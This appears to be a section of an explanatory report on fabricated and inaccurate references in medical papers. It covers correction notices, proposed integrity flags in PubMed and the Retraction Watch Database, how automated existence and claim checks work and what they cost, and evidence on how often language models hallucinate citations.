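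The notice should therefore quote the original reference in full, state that the work doesn't exist, give the replacement, and state whether the replacement supports the same claim. If the authors can't find a real source for the claim, the journal has to remove or qualify it. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, a critique of a medical ethics commentary, asks journals to make corrections "indexed and prominent", so that people who find the paper through a database also see the correction.

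### A warning flag in PubMed or Crossref

PubMed already links a paper's record to its correction, expression of concern or retraction, and publishers can register the same notices with Crossref. Both systems depend on the journal publishing a notice first. Nearly all the papers in the audit had no notice, so the integrity information proposed in the audit would add little unless it could appear before the publisher finishes its investigation.

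A useful flag would identify the reference as well as the paper. For the *DARU* article, the record might contain:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Oransky, "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research", Nature, 2019 |
| Finding | The cited article does not exist |
| Evidence | The supposed author did not write it |
| Checked by | Name of the person or organisation, with the date |
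| Status | Reported, confirmed, corrected or withdrawn |
| Notice | Link to the journal's correction or retraction, if there is one |

Reference managers and checkers could then warn anyone who cites the paper. They could also recognise the invented title if it appeared in another manuscript.

Deciding who should be allowed to set the flag is harder. Publishers can question the authors, but they are slow and may not want to publicize their mistakes. The National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, could screen its whole archive as the audit did, but with the audit's precision, up to about 360 papers would carry an undeserved public warning. Readers could report cases faster than either, but some would have grudges.

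A sensible compromise would be to send unconfirmed reports to the publisher privately, and to show a public flag in the index once a person has repeated the search and given the publisher a fixed time to reply. Authors would need a way to have a mistaken flag removed. As a precedent, the Retraction Watch Database uses the label "EOC Lifted" when a journal withdraws an expression of concern.

Neither PubMed nor Crossref appears to have introduced such a flag by early December 2026.

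### A category in the Retraction Watch Database

The Retraction Watch Database lists one or more standard reasons for each retraction, but none is specific to references to works that don't exist. Fabricated references fall under "Concerns/Issues about Referencing/Attributions", which also covers disputes about credit and papers that cite work under an expression of concern, so a search for that reason returns those cases too. Adding the reason for computer-generated content would narrow the results, but it would leave out cases in which nobody had established that the authors used AI.

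A separate category for fabricated references would let anyone count these retractions by year, publisher or field, and measure how long they took. It would also show which authors had several papers retracted for this reason. Without having to read each notice to find out what was wrong with the references, researchers could repeat the audit's check of whether publishers had acted.

Adding a reason for fabricated references to the Retraction Watch database should be fairly easy. According to its log, Retraction Watch added "Paper Mill" as a reason in February 2021 and one for concerns about methods in November 2025. When it added a reason for articles that publishers had duplicated by mistake, in January 2021, it finished updating the existing entries within four weeks. But as of 7 September 2026, four months after the audit, the log showed no new reason for fabricated references.

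A new category would still miss many cases if journals follow Topaz's advice. Most of the affected papers in the audit had only one or two fabricated references, and journals would usually correct such papers instead of retracting them. Retraction Watch advises people who study corrections to use another database, because its own selection of corrections is skewed. Tracking most of these papers would require Crossref or PubMed to record the reason for each correction.

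## What an existence check misses, and whether better AI models will make it unnecessary

A reference can pass an existence check and still not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose a paper states that a drug prevents strokes, but cites a real trial that tested the drug only for migraine. A database will confirm that the trial exists and that its authors and DOI are correct. A person or a program has to read the trial to find the mistake. Such mistakes were common in medicine long before language models, and they far outnumber fabricated references.

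### How often real references fail to support the claim

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers compared cited works with the text that cited them. The studies covered about 32,000 "quotations" from 1984 to 2022, before language models could have had much influence. A quotation here means any statement that an author attributes to a source, even in the author's own words. Overall, 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way, and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source.

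One early study's example of a major error was a claim that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span. The cited source never mentioned the syndrome. The study's example of a minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The rates varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The average may also be too low. Many of the studies counted references instead of quotations, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations by assuming 1.56 per reference. The studies that needed this estimate had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the others.

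*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by the same researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), had put the total at 25.4%. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 older studies, the total was 17.0%, and they found no trend over the whole period, so the drop to 16.9% is not an improvement in citing.

A paper with 40 references, at 1.56 quotations per reference, makes about 62 statements that cite a source, and about five of them are major errors. The same paper would contain about 0.1 fabricated references, even at the higher estimate for PubMed Central (0.27%). Major errors are thus more than 40 times as common as fabricated references.

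These figures support the view of Mohammad Hosseini, the research ethicist who called the Lancet audit simplistic. He told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are "low-hanging fruit" and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a "bigger and more important problem". The old studies can't show how much of that problem comes from AI, but they show that it was already large without AI.

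### What language models add

Baethge and Jergas's data end in 2022, so they can't show whether authors now cite less accurately. Tests of the models themselves give some indication. *Generating Medical Errors*, an early account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), noted that there was very little evidence on whether models could back up their medical claims. The institute's researchers developed a method to test whether the models' references supported their statements.

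A newer test, *HalluHard* (2026), has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions after each one. A claim counted as hallucinated if its reference was invented, or was real but did not support it. In February 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of its claims.

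The 30% is not comparable with the 16.9% for human authors, because the questions were deliberately hard, the 30% includes invented references, and authors can correct a model's answer before they publish it. Errors also became more frequent later in a conversation, because the models built on their earlier mistakes. This finding is more useful to editors, since an author who revises a draft over many rounds with a chatbot runs the same risk.

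Bias in the choice of references is harder to see, because every reference can be real and support its sentence. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the works six models chose to cite with those human authors cited. For five of the models, the preference for older papers was strongest in "contrasting" citations, which set a work against another finding or view. GPT-5.1's contrasting citations were 2.8 years older than the human ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 3.1 years older. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 1.5-year gap could be due to chance. An author who relied on such a model might answer objections the field has abandoned and miss current ones.

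Zhao and colleagues found another bias in invented references, which disproportionately credited male scholars and people who were already prominent. An existence check removes those references, but a model's selection of real works may be biased in the same way. Nobody can spot a missing or one-sided citation without knowing what else the author could have cited. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect" inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations. That still seems right for bias and omissions, but programs can now look for inaccurate citations.

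### How a claim check works

A claim check begins where an existence check ends, with a reference that matches a real work. For example, a manuscript might state that surgeons "treated 42 patients with abscesses" and cite the study with 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The program would work through these steps:

1. Find each sentence that cites the study, and split it into separate claims if it makes more than one.
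2. Obtain the full text of the study.
3. Search it for the passages most relevant to each claim.
4. Compare the claim with those passages, usually with a language model.
5. Grade the support and show the editor both texts.

Here the program should find the passage with both numbers and grade the claim as partly supported. For the claim about Korsakoff's syndrome, it would find no relevant passage and grade the claim as unsupported.

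The automated judge in *HalluHard* works much this way. It extracts claims, plans a search for evidence, and downloads the sources, including PDFs. It then gives separate verdicts on whether the reference exists and whether its content supports the claim. A journal's tool should also keep these verdicts separate, because an editor will want to treat a misread study differently from an invented one.

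The first step, matching each source to the claim it is meant to support, is difficult. An author may put four references at the end of a sentence with two claims, and each source needs to support only one of them. If the program compares each source with the whole sentence, it could raise four false alarms.

The second step is the main practical obstacle, because many articles are behind paywalls and many books have no digital copy that a program can read. An abstract may leave out the number that the author cites, so a program that has read only the abstract should report the claim as not checked.

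One proposal would have journals require authors to upload the full text of every work they cite. This would provide the text needed to check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. It would also stop most invented references, since authors cannot upload an article that doesn't exist. But it wouldn't prove that authors had read the works, and they would have to collect 40 files for a typical paper, including scans of books. Publishers would also need to settle whether copyright allows the uploads.

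### What is known about their accuracy

Grounded AI and Silverchair describe a claim analysis in Veracity, which editors can use through ScholarOne, but their descriptions don't show how well it works. When Nature's journalists checked the tool's results by hand, they looked at whether the cited works existed, so their findings provide no evidence about its claim analysis. The 30% in HalluHard is a failure rate for chatbots, so a journal can't use it as the error rate of a claim checker.

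A fair test would run the program on citations that people have already graded, and report the share of unsupported claims it flags and the share of supported claims it wrongly flags. The studies that Baethge and Jergas collected suggest a limit on how well any program could do. In the seven that reported agreement between raters, the average kappa was 0.73. At that level, two raters who each judged about 17% of quotations wrong would disagree on about 8% of all quotations. That is a lot compared with the 17% judged wrong, so the program's "errors" in such a test would include many cases that people also dispute.

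### Too many true flags

The main problem with an existence check is false alarms, whereas a claim check would find more real errors than a journal could deal with.

The example journal, with 1,000 manuscripts of 40 references each, would have about 62,000 statements to check. If major errors were as common as in published papers, about 5,000 of those statements would contain one. Suppose a program caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the other statements. With these invented rates, it would catch about 4,500 major errors and raise about 2,900 false alarms.

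| | Existence check | Claim check |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 40,000 references | 62,400 statements |
| Assumed false-alarm rate | 2% | 5% |
| True flags | 90 | about 4,500 |
| False flags | 798 | about 2,900 |
| Precision | 10% | 61% |
| Staff time | 74 hours at five minutes a flag | about 1,200 hours at ten minutes a flag |

Most of the claim check's flags would be correct, even with the higher false-alarm rate, because errors of this kind are common. But reading the flags would take most of a full-time job. The journal also couldn't reject manuscripts for having such an error, because more than 99% of them would have at least one if the errors were spread evenly.

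A claim check therefore makes more sense as an aid to authors and reviewers than as a filter. The journal could send the results to the author along with the reviewers' comments and ask for corrections in the revision. Its staff could focus on statements where an error would do the most harm, such as a recommended dose or the results of the trials in a systematic review. For a review that combines ten trials, an editor would need to compare only ten sources with the manuscript.

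### How authors may adapt

Once authors know a journal looks up every reference, they have a reason to run a checker before submitting. Many will use the result to correct a garbled title or remove an invented work, which is what the journal wants.

Others may replace the invented work with a real one they haven't read, which now takes little effort. The blog post *Is the fake citation problem a solved problem* argues that language models with the right tools can make a reasonable first attempt at finding real literature on a question. An author can give such a model a sentence and ask for something to cite. The new reference will pass the existence check even if it doesn't support the sentence, and readers will find this harder to notice than a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

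Marie Atallah's article on bowel surgery contained 12 fabricated references. She later gave Retraction Watch a second list, which contained more non-existent works, and then a third with real ones. She had said that she collected her sources in a reference manager, so the third list may be the one she had used all along, but an outsider who saw only that list could not tell whether it was. The case is weak evidence about how authors respond to automated checks, because Atallah was answering a journalist's questions rather than trying to pass a journal's checker.

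A better test would be to repeat the old quotation studies on papers from journals that have introduced an existence check. If fabricated references became rarer and quotation errors stayed at about 17%, authors would mostly be correcting their reference lists, but if quotation errors rose, many would probably be replacing fabricated references with works they hadn't read.

An editor who suspects that a reference was swapped can do a claim check on it without software, by asking the author which page or table supports the sentence that cites it. The author has to open the work, or at least have a tool search it, to answer, and the editor can check the answer in a minute or two.

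In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis raises a broader concern. A long reference list used to suggest that its author had put in some work. Now that a tool can produce one almost effortlessly, its length and breadth are no longer credible evidence of effort or understanding, even if every work on the list exists.

### The case that the problem is passing

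On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's weekly round-up of links, *Weekend reads* (2026), carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline probably refers to a Stanford University study that came out on 2 November. The Russian report by Губайловский covered the same study on 24 November.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and searched for each source it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fabricated. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did.

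Queen and Zou classed the finding as "expired", along with 21 others. They fitted a trend line through the results of the 20 models and called a finding expired if the effect had fallen to a fifth of its original size or less by 30 September 2026. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so this finding could count as expired while the trend line still put the fabrication rate at one citation in nine. The best models are evidently far below that. Turner (2026), in a post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the case study as showing that their rate is at or close to zero.

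This is a large change from the figures people usually quote. The Lancet letter gives a range of 30% to 69% for the share of references that language models fabricate, but that range comes from older systems. The top of the range matches an early test in which ChatGPT invented 41 of 59 references in answers to medical questions.

Old figures remain in use partly because journals publish slowly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median delay between the release of the tested models and publication was 474 days overall and 531 days in 2026. A rate in a new journal article therefore often describes a model that many users have already replaced.

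### Why the measured rates still disagree

Other tests from 2026 found much higher rates than Queen and Zou did.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 55% of citations fabricated |
| *HalluHard*, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | About 60% of claims had an invented or unsupportive source |
| *HalluHard*, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | About 30%, counted the same way |
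| *HalluHard*, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2%, counted the same way |
| Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Five models released in 2026, without web search | 35.3% of answers fabricated |
| Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 without web search | 10.2% of answers fabricated; it declined about half the time |
| Queen and Zou, November 2026 | GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rarely fabricated a citation |

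Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A model that writes a short literature review can choose what to cite, so it can stick to famous papers that it recalls accurately. In the test by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, the model had to supply the one reference missing from a passage or indicate that it couldn't. Most of the passages had a fabricated reference when published, so there may have been no suitable work to find.

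Authors ask for both kinds of help. Looking for a source to support a sentence written from memory is closer to the second test, on which models still did badly in 2026. Problems may also remain in small fields, since Queen and Zou found that hallucinations in niche subjects had declined but not disappeared.

*HalluHard* found that web search halved the failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5, to 30%, but that getting the content right remained difficult. Search mainly helps a model find works that exist, so many of the remaining failures are likely to be citations of real sources that don't support the claim. If so, as models improve, a larger share of their citation errors will be ones that an existence check can't find.

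### Is hallucination inherent?

In a March 2026 paper quoted by Retraction Watch, Hosseini and Resnik expect fabricated citations to persist because hallucinating is "inextricably linked to how LLMs operate". This describes a model that answers from memory well. Better training can make such a model guess less often, but it can't guarantee that the next reference is real.

The argument is much weaker for a system that looks up each work before citing it. The system can discard any reference it fails to find, however often the underlying model invents one. But such a system still needs the existence check, which it runs itself before the author sees the text. An editor can't tell from a manuscript whether the author used such a system, an older model without search, or a good system whose output a second chatbot later garbled. The blog post that calls the problem solved concedes that this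 won't stop people from "doing the dumb thing".

Better models don't automatically lead to fewer fabricated references in print. Models improved a good deal between 2023 and early 2026, yet the rate of fabricated references in the Lancet audit rose more than twelvefold. Presumably many more authors had begun to use the models, which outweighed the drop in the share of generated references that were fabricated. The number of authors limits how long this can continue. If the newest models really do fabricate almost nothing, and authors switch to them, the count should fall.

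Any fall in fabricated citations will take time to show. The audit ended in February 2026, before the models that did well in the Stanford study came out. Journals take months to publish a paper, so most papers written with the help of those models in autumn 2026 will appear in 2027.

Topaz's answer to the optimists is that the "damage is already done", since better models do not remove the fabricated references already in print.

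### If fabricated references become rare

If fabrications became rarer, an existence check would find fewer of them but take almost as much staff time. If better models cut the number of fabricated references at the example journal from 100 a year to 10, a checker with 90% recall would find nine of them. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would still raise about 800 false flags, so only about one flag in 90 would be correct. Staff would spend about seven and a half hours per fabricated reference found, up from 50 minutes.

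At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the checker would raise 40 false flags along with the same nine fabrications, and each fabrication would take less than half an hour to find. So a journal that expects the problem to shrink has more reason to look for a checker with few false alarms, even if it misses some fabrications. Better models may also help, because a model that searches reliably can clear more false flags before a person sees them.

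People may also become less careful as the tools improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that users might stop checking facts once AI is right often enough. An author who hasn't seen an invented work for a year probably won't look up each reference, and neither will an editor who has cleared 90 flags in a row. An automated check stays equally thorough even when it seldom finds anything, which is a reason to keep running it.
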